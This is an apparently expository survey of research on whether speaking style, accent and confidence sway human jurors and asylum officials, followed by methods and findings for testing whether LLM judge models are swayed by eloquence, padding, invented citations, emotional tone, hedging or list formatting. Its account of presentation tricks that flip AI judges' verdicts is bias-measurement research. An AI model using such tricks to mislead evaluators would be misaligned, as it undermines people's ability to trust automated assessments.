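Research on accents has been less consistent. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why Don't We Believe Non-native Speakers?*, played trivia statements to Americans, who marked how true each seemed on a 14-centimetre line. Statements averaged 7.5 in a native accent and about 6.9 in a foreign one, even though the listeners knew that the speakers were reading statements supplied by the experimenter. Lev-Ari and Keysar argued that accented speech is harder to process and that listeners mistake this difficulty for doubt about the claim. But Souza and Markman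 (2013), in *Foreign Accent Does Not Influence Cognitive Judgments*, found no such effect in a series of experiments, and Stocker (2017), in *The Impact of Foreign Accent on Credibility*, found none in Switzerland.

An accent can still harm a speaker through prejudice. In *Accents of Guilt?* (2002), Dixon, Mahoney and Cocks played British students a recorded police interview. The students thought the suspect more likely to be guilty when he had a Birmingham accent than when he had a standard one. Low fluency is an unlikely explanation, because British listeners seldom struggle to understand a Birmingham accent, but many associate it with low social class. This was a single experiment with students, but it shows why the failed replications don't settle whether accents matter in court, since they used trivia, about which people have few stereotypes.

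### How much manner reveals about lying

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo (2006), 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly accepted 61% of the true statements but caught only 47% of the lies. American courts assume that liars speak differently, which would make it reasonable to pay attention to how a witness speaks. Bond and DePaulo note that federal jurors in the Eighth Circuit could be instructed to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" and "manner of testifying".

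Listeners believed about 61% of true statements and 52% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.17. If half of all statements are true, one that a typical listener believes should have only a 54% chance of being true.

Most of this small ability seems to come from the words. People who saw a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. With sound alone they reached 53%, and with sound and picture 54%. In direct comparisons, people who read a transcript did better than those who watched a silent video, and about as well as those who heard the speaker. *Cues to Deception* (2003), by DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, also supports this. It examined 158 supposed signs of lying, such as fidgeting and looking away. Nearly three quarters had no connection with lying, and most of the others had only a weak one.

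Jurors could be better at spotting lies than the listeners in these experiments, who mostly judged brief statements by strangers, often about trivial matters. A witness in court faces cross-examination and other evidence that may contradict the story. But these advantages come from checking testimony against something else, and they give no extra reason to trust demeanour. The experiments also typically used equal numbers of lies and truths, a feature that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. If 90% of statements were true, the same listeners would judge about 60% of them correctly, because they lean towards belief.

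Bond and DePaulo also found that people looked more deceptive when they were motivated to be believed, a more worrying result for courts. They suggest that a truthful speaker with a lot to lose can come to look anxious and tormented, like the popular image of a liar.

### Asylum interviews

Few asylum applicants can bring documents or witnesses from the country they fled, so the decision often depends on whether an official believes their account. In the United States, the REAL ID Act of 2005 lets officials judge credibility by an applicant's demeanour, candour and responsiveness. It also lets them find against an applicant because of any inconsistency, even one that isn't central to the claim.

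Consistency is better evidence than demeanour, but it is weaker than the law assumes. *Discrepancies in Autobiographical Memories* (Herlihy, Scragg and Turner, 2002) describes a study in which 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia were interviewed twice about the same events. Britain had already admitted them under a resettlement programme, so they had little reason to invent anything. Their accounts still often changed between interviews, more in peripheral details than in central ones. Among people with severe post-traumatic stress, the discrepancies increased with the time between interviews. An official who treats such changes as signs of lying will therefore tend to disbelieve traumatised people whose cases have taken a long time. Demeanour is also less reliable because many applicants speak through an interpreter, who chooses the words and may add or remove hesitations.

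Outcomes also depend on who is judging. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. That gap is far too large to come from differences in the cases alone. It doesn't show that the judges were responding to eloquence, since they may have disagreed about the law or conditions in Colombia. It also doesn't show how many decisions were wrong, because nobody knows which applicants were telling the truth.

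The same study found that 46% of applicants with a lawyer won asylum, compared with only 16% of those without one. This large gap may partly reflect which applicants get lawyers, rather than what the lawyers do for them. Lawyers with limited time will take the applicants who seem likely to win, and applicants with money for a lawyer may also have money to obtain documents. To measure what the lawyer contributes, researchers need cases in which lawyers are assigned at random.

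### What a better lawyer changes

A Philadelphia court assigned about one in five poor defendants charged with murder to the city's public defenders, and the rest to private lawyers whom it appointed and paid. Since assignment did not depend on the case, the two groups of defendants should have been alike on average. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) found that the public defenders' clients were, in relative terms, 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to receive a life sentence, and that their expected time in prison was 24% shorter.

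Defendants in both groups were found guilty of about the same number of charges. The defenders apparently did more to get people convicted of something less serious than to get them acquitted of everything. Much of that work happens in negotiations with the prosecutor, before any jury hears a speech.

Anderson and Heaton also interviewed judges and lawyers about the reasons. The public defenders worked in teams on a salary and had investigators to find witnesses. The appointed lawyers often worked alone for low fees, which gave them little reason to prepare thoroughly, and they depended for future work on judges who might prefer quick trials. A defender who finds an alibi witness or spots a legal flaw in a charge changes the merits of the case, because the jury has different evidence or different rules apply. The 19% figure therefore measures everything a better-supported lawyer does, and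 eloquence could account for any part of it, including almost none.

Comparing lawyers within one office removes some of these differences. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2007), Abrams and Yoon studied public defenders in Las Vegas, whose office assigned cases at random. Clients of lawyers with ten years' experience spent, on average, 17% less time in prison than clients of first-year lawyers. The lawyers had the same employer and support, so pay and investigators can't explain much of the gap. But with experience, lawyers gain knowledge of the law, the local prosecutors and the usual plea terms as well as speaking skill.

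A more direct measure of the quality of argument comes from Justice Harry Blackmun of the US Supreme Court, who privately graded the lawyers who appeared before him. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) found that the justices were more likely to vote for the side with the higher grade, even after allowing for their political leanings. The justices already had written briefs from both sides, so the oral arguments probably added few new facts. But a lawyer with a strong case finds it easier to argue well, and Blackmun may have given better grades to arguments he agreed with. A clean test would need a good speaker and a poor one to argue the same case before judges who had read the whole file, which doesn't happen in real courts because they decide each case only once.

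### From the laboratory to the jury room

Experiments on fluency and speech style can show that style has an effect because they control what differs between conditions, but they usually test students who hear a few minutes of testimony and then fill in a rating scale. Studies of real cases have real stakes and verdicts but can't separate style from substance. The effects found in experiments could be smaller in a trial, where jurors hear many witnesses and get used to how each one talks. They could also be larger, because a skilled lawyer can combine repetition, confident wording and a clear story over several days. The large effect of reordering the evidence in the Johnson trial suggests that how a whole case is presented can matter much more than any single feature of style.

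For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided, and the judge agreed with the jury in 78% of them. This is one sign that jurors mostly follow the evidence. Judges have more practice in discounting rhetoric, so they would probably have disagreed with juries more often if rhetoric decided most cases. But judge and jury heard the same lawyers, and a speech that misled one may also have misled the other.

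Jurors decide together, but nearly all the experiments on speech measure one listener at a time. Deliberation can correct individual mistakes, as when one juror remembers an exhibit that another forgot, but it is less likely to correct a mistake that most of the jurors share. Suppose that in an evenly balanced case, each of twelve jurors independently has a 50% chance of favouring the defence before discussion. The defence then has a 39% chance of starting with a majority. If a slightly more eloquent lawyer raises each juror's chance to 55%, the chance of a majority rises to 53%. Kalven and Zeisel found that the side with a majority on the first ballot nearly always won, so a small bias in each juror would have a larger effect on the verdict.

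The same five-point effect on individual jurors would rarely change a verdict when the merits are lopsided. If each juror has an 80% chance of favouring the stronger side and good advocacy for the weaker side cuts that to 75%, the stronger side's chance of a first majority falls only from 98% to 95%.

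## How to test whether a judge follows eloquence or merits

Unlike a court, a judge model can decide the same case hundreds of times, usually with no memory of earlier trials. An experimenter can therefore change how each side presents its case, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Crossing merits with eloquence

The experimenter first needs disputes in which the right side is known, such as whether the carpet stain was on the signed list. For each dispute, they write down the facts and arguments available to each side and how certain each fact is. They then use these notes to write a plain account and an eloquent account for each side. For example, both of the tenant's accounts must mention the list, the two signatures and the nail holes, and no other facts or arguments.

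They then cross the two factors by testing each dispute in four versions, with only the right side eloquent, only the wrong side, both or neither. If only the right side were ever eloquent, a correct verdict could be due to its eloquence or its merits. They run each version in both orders, tenant first and landlord first, in case the judge has a position bias, and repeat each order several times because a model can give different verdicts on identical text. With three repetitions, one dispute takes 24 trials and a hundred disputes take 2,400.

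These invented results are for trials in which exactly one side was eloquent. Each figure is how often the judge chose that kind of side.

| | Eloquent | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Right side** | 92% | 68% |
| **Wrong side** | 32% | 8% |

Each diagonal adds up to 100% because a right and eloquent side always faces a wrong and plain one. On average, the judge chose a right side 80% of the time and a wrong side 20%, so the effect of merits is 60 percentage points. It chose an eloquent side 62% of the time and a plain one 38%, so the effect of eloquence is 24 points. This judge mostly follows the merits, but moving the eloquence from the right side to the wrong side raises its error rate from 8% to 32%.

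Some tests of judge models don't cover every combination of eloquence and merit. CALM, a set of bias tests for models that compare two answers (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Justice or Prejudice?*), adds padding only to the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding would pass this test easily but err whenever the better answer was padded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran nine of CALM's tests and also added padding and fake citations to the better answer. They shuffled the order of the answers too, because CALM's data always showed the better one first.

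### The same result as a logistic regression

Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks the side presented first. Let *M* be 1 if that side is right and −1 if it is wrong. Let *E* be 1 if only that side is eloquent, −1 if only its opponent is, and 0 if their styles match. The regression is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β*ₘ*M* + *β*ₑ*E*.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of picking the first side, and *α* measures position bias, which is zero in this example. The 92% gives *β*ₘ + *β*ₑ = ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44, and the 68% gives *β*ₘ − *β*ₑ = ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. So *β*ₘ is about 1.60 and *β*ₑ about 0.84. Being eloquent instead of plain multiplies a side's odds of winning by about 5.4, and being right instead of wrong multiplies them by about 24.

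The regression is useful because an effect in percentage points depends on how close the dispute is. If eloquence always shifts the log-odds by 0.84, then in an evenly balanced dispute a side wins 70% of the time when it is the eloquent one and 30% when its opponent is, a gap of 40 points. In a dispute so easy that the judge is right 98% of the time when the styles match, the gap is less than 4 points. A test of easy disputes can therefore make a judge seem almost unaffected by eloquence.

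*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) fits a similar regression to models' answers, with several factors and interaction terms that show whether one factor changes the effect of another. It groups answers by question when calculating margins of error, because a model's answers to the same question tend to be alike. Verdicts can be grouped by dispute for the same reason, since ten verdicts on one dispute carry less information than one verdict on each of ten disputes.

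### Why accuracy hides the bias

The judge in the example is right 80% of the time on average, so its average accuracy doesn't distinguish it from a judge that ignores style and is right 80% of the time in every condition. Comparing that average with the judge's accuracy on plain accounts hardly helps to reveal the bias. The regression predicts that the judge would be right 83% of the time if both sides wrote plainly, so making one side eloquent at random lowers its accuracy by only three points. The gain when the right side is eloquent offsets most of the loss when the wrong side is. If the right side were better written throughout a test set, the biased judge would score 92% and the unbiased one 80%.

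The 24 points are also a net figure, so if polish helps a side in some disputes and hurts it in others, the effects partly cancel out. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three AI systems then chose a remedy for each complaint. The rates at which the groups got money differed by less than half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. An experiment should therefore report how often decisions flip as well as the average effect.

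### Noise, order and rewording

Some verdicts would have changed even if the judge had seen the identical case again. The simplest correction is to send each case twice without changes, measure how often the verdict differs, and subtract this noise floor from the flip rate. Lukassen and colleagues call the remainder the excess.

A test that changes several things at once needs a baseline for each. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) separates the effect of an opponent's prestige from the effect of disagreement. A model answers a question and then reconsiders, either alone, after an anonymous opponent gives the opposite answer, or after an opponent labelled as an expert does so. The opponent gives no reasons. The rate at which the model changes its answer alone is the first baseline. The increase with an anonymous opponent is due to disagreement, and any further increase with an expert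 is due to prestige. An experimenter who compared only the expert with no opponent would attribute both effects to prestige.

Swapping the order of the two sides can reveal position bias. Repeating a case in the same order can't, since a judge may favour the first side every time. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small judge models each judged 100 pairs of answers again in the same order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the model. Averaging over both orders keeps position bias from being mistaken for an effect of merits or eloquence, though it doesn't make the judge any better. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses the effect of order as its noise level. Reordering alone changed whether the verdict was correct on 8% of claims, so smaller differences between fact-checking methods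 mean little.

The least obvious baseline is rewording, since a verdict may change because the text is different and not because it is more eloquent. Priest measured how far one system's probabilities for the possible remedies moved under increasingly large changes, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). They moved by 0.021 on average when the system scored the same text twice and by 0.058 when the remedies appeared in reverse order. They differed by 0.091 between two models' rewrites of a complaint in the same social style, and by 0.092 when the social styles differed too. Without the same-style comparison, someone could have attributed the 0.092 to social style, when almost all of it came from rewording. The deposit experiment likewise needs a second plain account from each side, to show how often verdicts change between two equally plain texts.

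### A judge that looks steady because it guesses

A judge that tosses a coin will contradict itself on half of all repeated cases and on half of all rewritten ones. Its excess is zero, the same as for a judge that style cannot sway. Ordinary noise has a milder form of this effect. Suppose that an identical case gets a different verdict with probability *q*, that a change of style would reverse a share *s* of the verdicts if there were no noise, and that noise affects all cases equally. The observed flip rate is then

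*s*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *s*)*q* = *q* + *s*(1 − 2*q*),

because two verdicts differ when either the style or the noise reverses one of them, but not when both do. Subtracting the noise floor leaves *s*(1 − 2*q*). With a noise floor of 10%, the excess is 80% of the true effect, and with a noise floor of 30% it is only 40%.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how judges respond to rewording of their instructions, and also had to deal with judges that disagree with themselves. They draw no conclusions about a judge on any task where it agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. This noise can be hard to notice. In a pilot they discarded, a wrong setting made a judge so noisy that the effect of rewording disappeared entirely, and the output showed no sign of the error.

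A judge can also be perfectly consistent and useless. One that always picks the first account has a noise floor of zero and, averaged over both orders, shows no effect of either eloquence or merits. A small effect of eloquence is therefore reassuring only if the effect of merits is large. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because it always put the correct answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have looked perfect.

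### Checking that a rewrite kept the facts

Two writers given the same facts may not report the same ones. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an experiment in which lay people and trained lawyers drafted claims from the same fact patterns. Retired judges, who did not know who wrote each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall. But the lay drafters were also worse at reporting the legally relevant details, so the lawyers' claims were better in content as well as polish.

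Models can change content too. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, reports that they tend to make a text more positive, which could turn an argument against something into one in favour. Even if only one in ten eloquent accounts contained a decisive new fact, that could produce up to 20 of the 24 points in the example, ten when the right side has the eloquent account and ten when the wrong side does.

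People should compare the rewrites with the originals and look for anything added, dropped or made more certain. For *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), human reviewers checked 60 pairs and found 56 equivalent in meaning, 4 slightly different and none materially different. With a sample that small, the true rate of material differences could still be as high as about 5%. GPT-4.1 called 569 of 570 pairs equivalent, but it was also one of the judges in the experiment, so its check was not independent.

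Priest used two models from outside the experiment to check whether the rewrites had changed any facts. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Both had caught at least 98% of the edits in which Priest deliberately changed a fact, so the disagreement seems to concern subtler changes. When Priest excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed, GPT-4o-mini's rate of conflicting decisions fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so changes of fact seem to explain little of its instability.

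The version written to be eloquent also has to be more eloquent than the other, or finding no effect would not show that the judge ignores eloquence. Readers can check the difference by comparing the versions in pairs. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025), people chose which of two research abstracts made stronger claims, and the majority choice matched a model's 88.4% of the time. A model could probably do much of this checking once people have validated it, although the strength of a claim depends partly on content.

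The model that writes the accounts should not judge them, because it may favour its own style. For this reason, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) kept their rewriting model out of the judging in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Using more than one rewriting model also helps. For one of Priest's systems, about 47% of the variation between versions of the same complaint came from which of two models had rewritten it.

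### Hedges and instructions

Some changes of wording carry information. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl et al., 2026) words the same false claims in 19 ways to see which versions models accept. Some versions are formal, poetic or in the tone people use with small children, and these change little except style. Others say London "might" be the capital of France, attribute the claim to hearsay or cite a reference work. A judge that gives more weight to a reference work than to a rumour is responding to the merits, even if this citation is false.

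Hedges are the hardest to classify. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), which tests how models rate job applicants' answers, adds phrases such as "I believe" in ways meant not to suggest that the applicant knows less. This is harder to do in a dispute, where a witness's certainty may be the point at issue. The safest approach is to note on the original sheet how certain each fact is and express the same certainty in both accounts. The experimenter can then test hedging as a separate factor in disputes where they know how sure the speaker should be.

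The instructions to the judge should stay the same word for word, because otherwise a change of task may be mistaken for a change of style. The withdrawn version of *JudgeSense* included an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answer, which made every judge look more inconsistent than it was. Several of CALM's tests leave the answers being judged unchanged. One tells the judge that most people prefer a particular answer, which measures deference to a majority.

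The setting can also change the task. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) shows models two conflicting answers, either side by side or in a conversation where a user objects to the model's first answer. Its hypothesis is that models give in more easily in conversation. If an experimenter put the plain account in one setting and the eloquent one in the other, they could mistake sycophancy for a response to eloquence.

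### Human panels and the nearest published experiment

Giving the same texts to a panel of people shows whether a judge model is more or less easily swayed than they are. If the verdicts of careful readers with plenty of time also change with the wording, the eloquent account may have made a real reason easier to see. People remember what they have read, so each panel member should see only one version of a dispute, which means the panel has to be large.

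A search for published experiments that vary style but not content in two-sided disputes found only one partial match, though others may exist. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had models write debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in the judge, sometimes for the right side and sometimes for the wrong one. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

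On average, the rewriting moved people's choices towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This is half the gap between how often people chose a side when it had the rewriting and how often they chose it when its opponent did. The full gap is about 17 points, and it measures the same thing as the 24 points in the worked example.

Only some of this is eloquence. The rewriting took four forms. Greater length added another reason with its own supporting facts, fallacies changed the reasoning, and a third form kept returning to one chosen interpretation of the evidence. Jargon, which restated ordinary facts in legal and forensic terms, was the closest to pure style. It moved choices by 7.2 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 17.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that jargon alone had any effect.

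The order of speakers was also fixed within each story. People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to order, but the two groups of stories were different, and the first may have been easier. Testing each story in both orders would have shown whether order caused the difference.

Six models also judged the debates, but only to filter them. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. In a story about a stolen trophy, five of the six models identified the culprit in the original debate, but all six chose the innocent suspect in one version where the other side used jargon. The filter favoured such results, so they can't show how often jargon sways a model. Liu and colleagues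 had planned to compare the models with the human panel but left that analysis out.

### Disputes without a right answer

In a hard case, such as the dispute over the nail holes, an experimenter can't measure the effect of merits but can still test for invariance, that is, check whether the verdict stays the same when only the style or the order changes. Priest tested for invariance because the complaint records show what firms did but not what they should have done. This test needs the same controls for noise, rewording and smuggled facts. However, a judge that always sides with the landlord can pass it while ignoring the merits.

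Another option is to vary the advocate. A stronger and a weaker advocate argue the same case, then swap sides, and the experimenter counts how often the stronger one wins. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability in roughly this way. The stronger advocate may win only by making better arguments, so they also investigate whether the legal content of arguments or their rhetorical form persuades more.

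Adding a speech to a case can also change its merits. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) introduces JuryBench, a set of controversial criminal cases that simulated jurors can decide with or without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement may contain reasons as well as emotion, and no prosecutor answers it, so a changed verdict could be a proper response to what the defendant said.

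The third option is to alter a decisive fact and see whether the verdict changes. Experts may disagree about a few nail holes, but most would side with the landlord if there were two hundred. Priest had a model write two opposite versions of each of 200 complaints, one adding a documented bank error and a financial loss, the other making the problem the customer's own mistake or something the customer had agreed to. Depending on the system, the gap between these versions was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest gap between social styles. These ratios rule out that the systems ignored style only because they ignored everything. They don't measure how well the systems weigh evidence, because a documented error is a very strong fact and a ratio also becomes huge when the effect of style is close to zero. A fact that should only just change the verdict would be a harder test.

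Some judges fail even when the change is large. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model wrote one reply that met a criterion and another that broke it, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. The judge, an older and fairly small Qwen model, passed the reply that met the criterion and failed the other in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both replies the same verdict in 39.6% and got both wrong in 17.8%. An invariance test would have counted many of the unchanged verdicts in the judge's favour.

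## How wording, length and confidence change a model's verdict on answers

Most experiments on judge models test how they grade answers to questions. In *Style Over Substance*, an early study first circulated in 2023, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed machine-written answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. When the judges rated several qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict, the models' evaluations improved, especially of factual accuracy, but the crowd workers' did not change significantly. The models may have noticed many of the errors when they gave overall verdicts but put too little weight on them.

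Ye and colleagues turned such observations into CALM, a suite of tests for twelve biases, and found that several of these biases swayed even the strong judges of 2024. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also covers twelve biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, was still highly susceptible to several of them.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who reran CALM's tests in October 2026. Their judges included two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows how often the judges chose the better answer when the researchers changed the presentation of one of the two answers.

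| Change | Judge | Neither answer changed | Worse answer changed | Better answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Padding** | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| | GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| | 2026 models (median) | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| **Invented citation** | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| | GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| | 2026 models (median) | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| **Emotional tone** | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
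| | GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 38% |
| | 2026 models (median) | 97% | 99% | 30% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with padding or citations, while the 2026 models penalised them. Presentation still affects the verdict, but a change that helped an answer a few years ago may now hurt it.

In the padding and tone tests, both answers reach the right result, and the "better" one is just clearer. In the citation test, the "better" answer is the one that a public dataset marks as preferred. That preference is debatable in some cases, which helps explain the low starting accuracy.

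The newer judges paid more attention to substance. When the better answer kept its correct result but its reasoning became nonsense, the 2026 models changed their verdict 93% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also had little position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond the noise floor, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

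### Length and lists

The padding consisted of redundant phrases, and the prompt instructed the judges to ignore length. The 2026 models still chose the better answer less often when it was padded. Penalizing padding is partly defensible, since it makes an explanation more tedious to read, but the competing answer was deliberately unclear.

Models react differently to length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five somewhat older judge models on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer answer, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When one answer was cut off, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so none of them simply disliked long answers. Formatting mattered more than position, and the judges mostly preferred markdown (a simple code for headings, bullet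 points and bold type) to plain prose.

*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint of November 2026, looked for biases by starting from human preferences instead of a fixed list. Its method first searches cases where people and judge models disagreed for features that might explain the disagreement. It then takes cases where they agreed, rewrites an answer to add one of these features and checks whether the model's verdict reverses. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the average reversal rates were:

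- 28.6% for turning an answer into a comprehensive list
- 19.6% for a focus on implementation
- 15.4% for a professional tone
- 8.3% for technical jargon
- 7.9% for a narrative structure.

The article's subheading gives 28.6% as the average across all five features, but the five figures average 16%. GPT-4o was especially sensitive to lists, which is where the headline's 39.4% comes from. In a separate test, changes in length reversed 36.6% of its verdicts.

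Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since a comprehensive list can cover points that the original left out and a focus on implementation may add useful steps. EconoTimes also doesn't report how often verdicts change when the answers stay the same, so some might have changed anyway. Narrative structure had the smallest effect, although story order had a large one on mock jurors. The two are only loosely comparable, because most answers don't describe disputed events that a reader has to piece together.

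Formatting has much less influence when one answer is plainly wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave wrong mathematics answers typeset equations and step headings, and reduced the correct ones to plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 97.6% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Google's small Gemma 4 model 91.2%. A judge can check the working in mathematics, but other researchers have still raised judge models' scores for mathematics answers by adding persuasive phrases.

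### Grammar, tone and dialect

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Google's guidance on auditing judge models, which still warns that judges can give too much weight to grammar. The right weight depends on the task, because grammar is part of the merits in a language exam but not in a physics exam or in the dispute over the tenant's deposit.

Emotional tone had the largest effect in the experiments by Lukassen and colleagues. A model rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing their conclusions. One angry answer to an arithmetic question begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The typical 2026 judge kept 56% of its original verdicts when the better answer sounded cheerful, but only 20% to 25% when it sounded sad, angry or fearful.

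This probably overstates the effect of tone alone. Helpfulness was one of the criteria in the judges' prompt, and an answer that insults the user is less helpful. Emotional rewriting can also make an explanation less clear, and the two original answers differed mainly in clarity. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which suggests that the rewrites differed in more than tone. A tenant's angry letter is different because nobody expects a party to a dispute to be as cheerful and helpful as a tutor. But the finding is a reason to test whether judge models mark down people who have been wronged for sounding angry.

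The evidence on dialect is more reassuring, though it comes from a different task. In Priest's experiment with rewritten consumer complaints, social style made almost no difference to how often each group got money. But those systems decided one complaint at a time. A system that has to choose between a dialect speaker and a standard speaker could still favour one of them, because a slight preference can decide a close comparison.

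### Confident and hedged answers

To test the effect of confidence, Yin and colleagues used questions that invite common misconceptions. They made the wrong answers assertive ("It is definitively established that...") and the correct ones tentative ("It is possible that..."). Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The confident tone therefore misled Opus on at most 1% of the questions, and because these figures cover only the altered pairs, some of the models' errors may have other causes.

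Hedging lowers scores more in job interviews, where the judge has less to check an answer against. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* describes simulated interviews in which seven models, including Llama 70B, Phi-4 and Command R+, scored answers on a five-point rubric. Each interview used ten questions from a set of 100, and each question had a confident answer and a hedged one with the same content. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, and all seven models scored the hedged answers lower. The abstract reports that hedged answers were rated 25.6% lower, but by these averages they were rated about 20% lower, while confident answers were rated about 25% higher. The models also recommended rejection more often for candidates who hedged.

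The result resembles the penalty human listeners give to powerless speech. The researchers were particularly concerned about women, who hedge more in interviews, but the difference they cite is small, at 22.1 hedges per thousand words for women and 20.3 for men. The penalty would fall mainly on people of either sex who hedge a lot, and its average effect on women as a group would be much smaller than the gap between the two sets of answers.

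A third experiment made the merits as equal as possible. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models (versions of Mistral, Zephyr, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) to compare two summaries of the same document. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases of each other. Making one summary more assertive raised the share of verdicts in its favour by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Padding a summary had a similar effect.

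These studies suggest that confident wording matters most when the judge can't tell which answer is right. But they used different models as well as different tasks, and the judges that best resisted confident wording were also the strongest models. Testing one strong model on all three tasks would show whether the tasks or the models explain the difference.

### Invented citations

The results on citations seem to conflict. Lukassen and colleagues found that invented citations made the 2026 models judge an answer less favorably. Yin and colleagues found that invented citations combined with scholarly jargon often led models to accept a false answer. When the wrong answers included both, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer only 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 51.0%, which is close to guessing.

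The difference may lie in how plausible the citations were. Lukassen and colleagues added theirs in brackets at the end of an answer, and some were absurd. One credited Nelson Mandela with a sentence about a young bird leaving its nest. Such quotations counted against an answer more than invented books or web addresses did. Yin and colleagues worked the citations into the argument, as in "According to a 2025 study by Dr. Smith at MIT", which looks like real evidence. The two studies also used different questions, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

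A judge may be right to mark down an obviously invented source, but if it has only the text, it has to guess whether a plausible source exists. A warning in the prompt about misleading signs of authority raised accuracy to 90.6% for Opus, 82.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 74.8% for Gemma 4, so many of the original errors were avoidable without looking anything up.

### Close calls

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no explanation. The probabilities let them measure how close each decision was, which a list of changed verdicts does not show. Most typed decision models are language models adapted for the purpose. A typical language-model judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much to run, so typed decision models could become common.

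Presentation mostly changed decisions that were already close. Across most of the tests, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model had originally given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. Each further 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip. This is what we would expect if presentation shifts the judge's preference by a fairly constant amount. But an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts, so their effects must have been much larger.

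Flip rates also miss some of the influence. On about a fifth of the prompts in the tests of tone, citations, order and claimed majorities, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. These shifts don't change who wins a single case, but they matter if someone uses the probability as a score.

### When the judge already has an opinion

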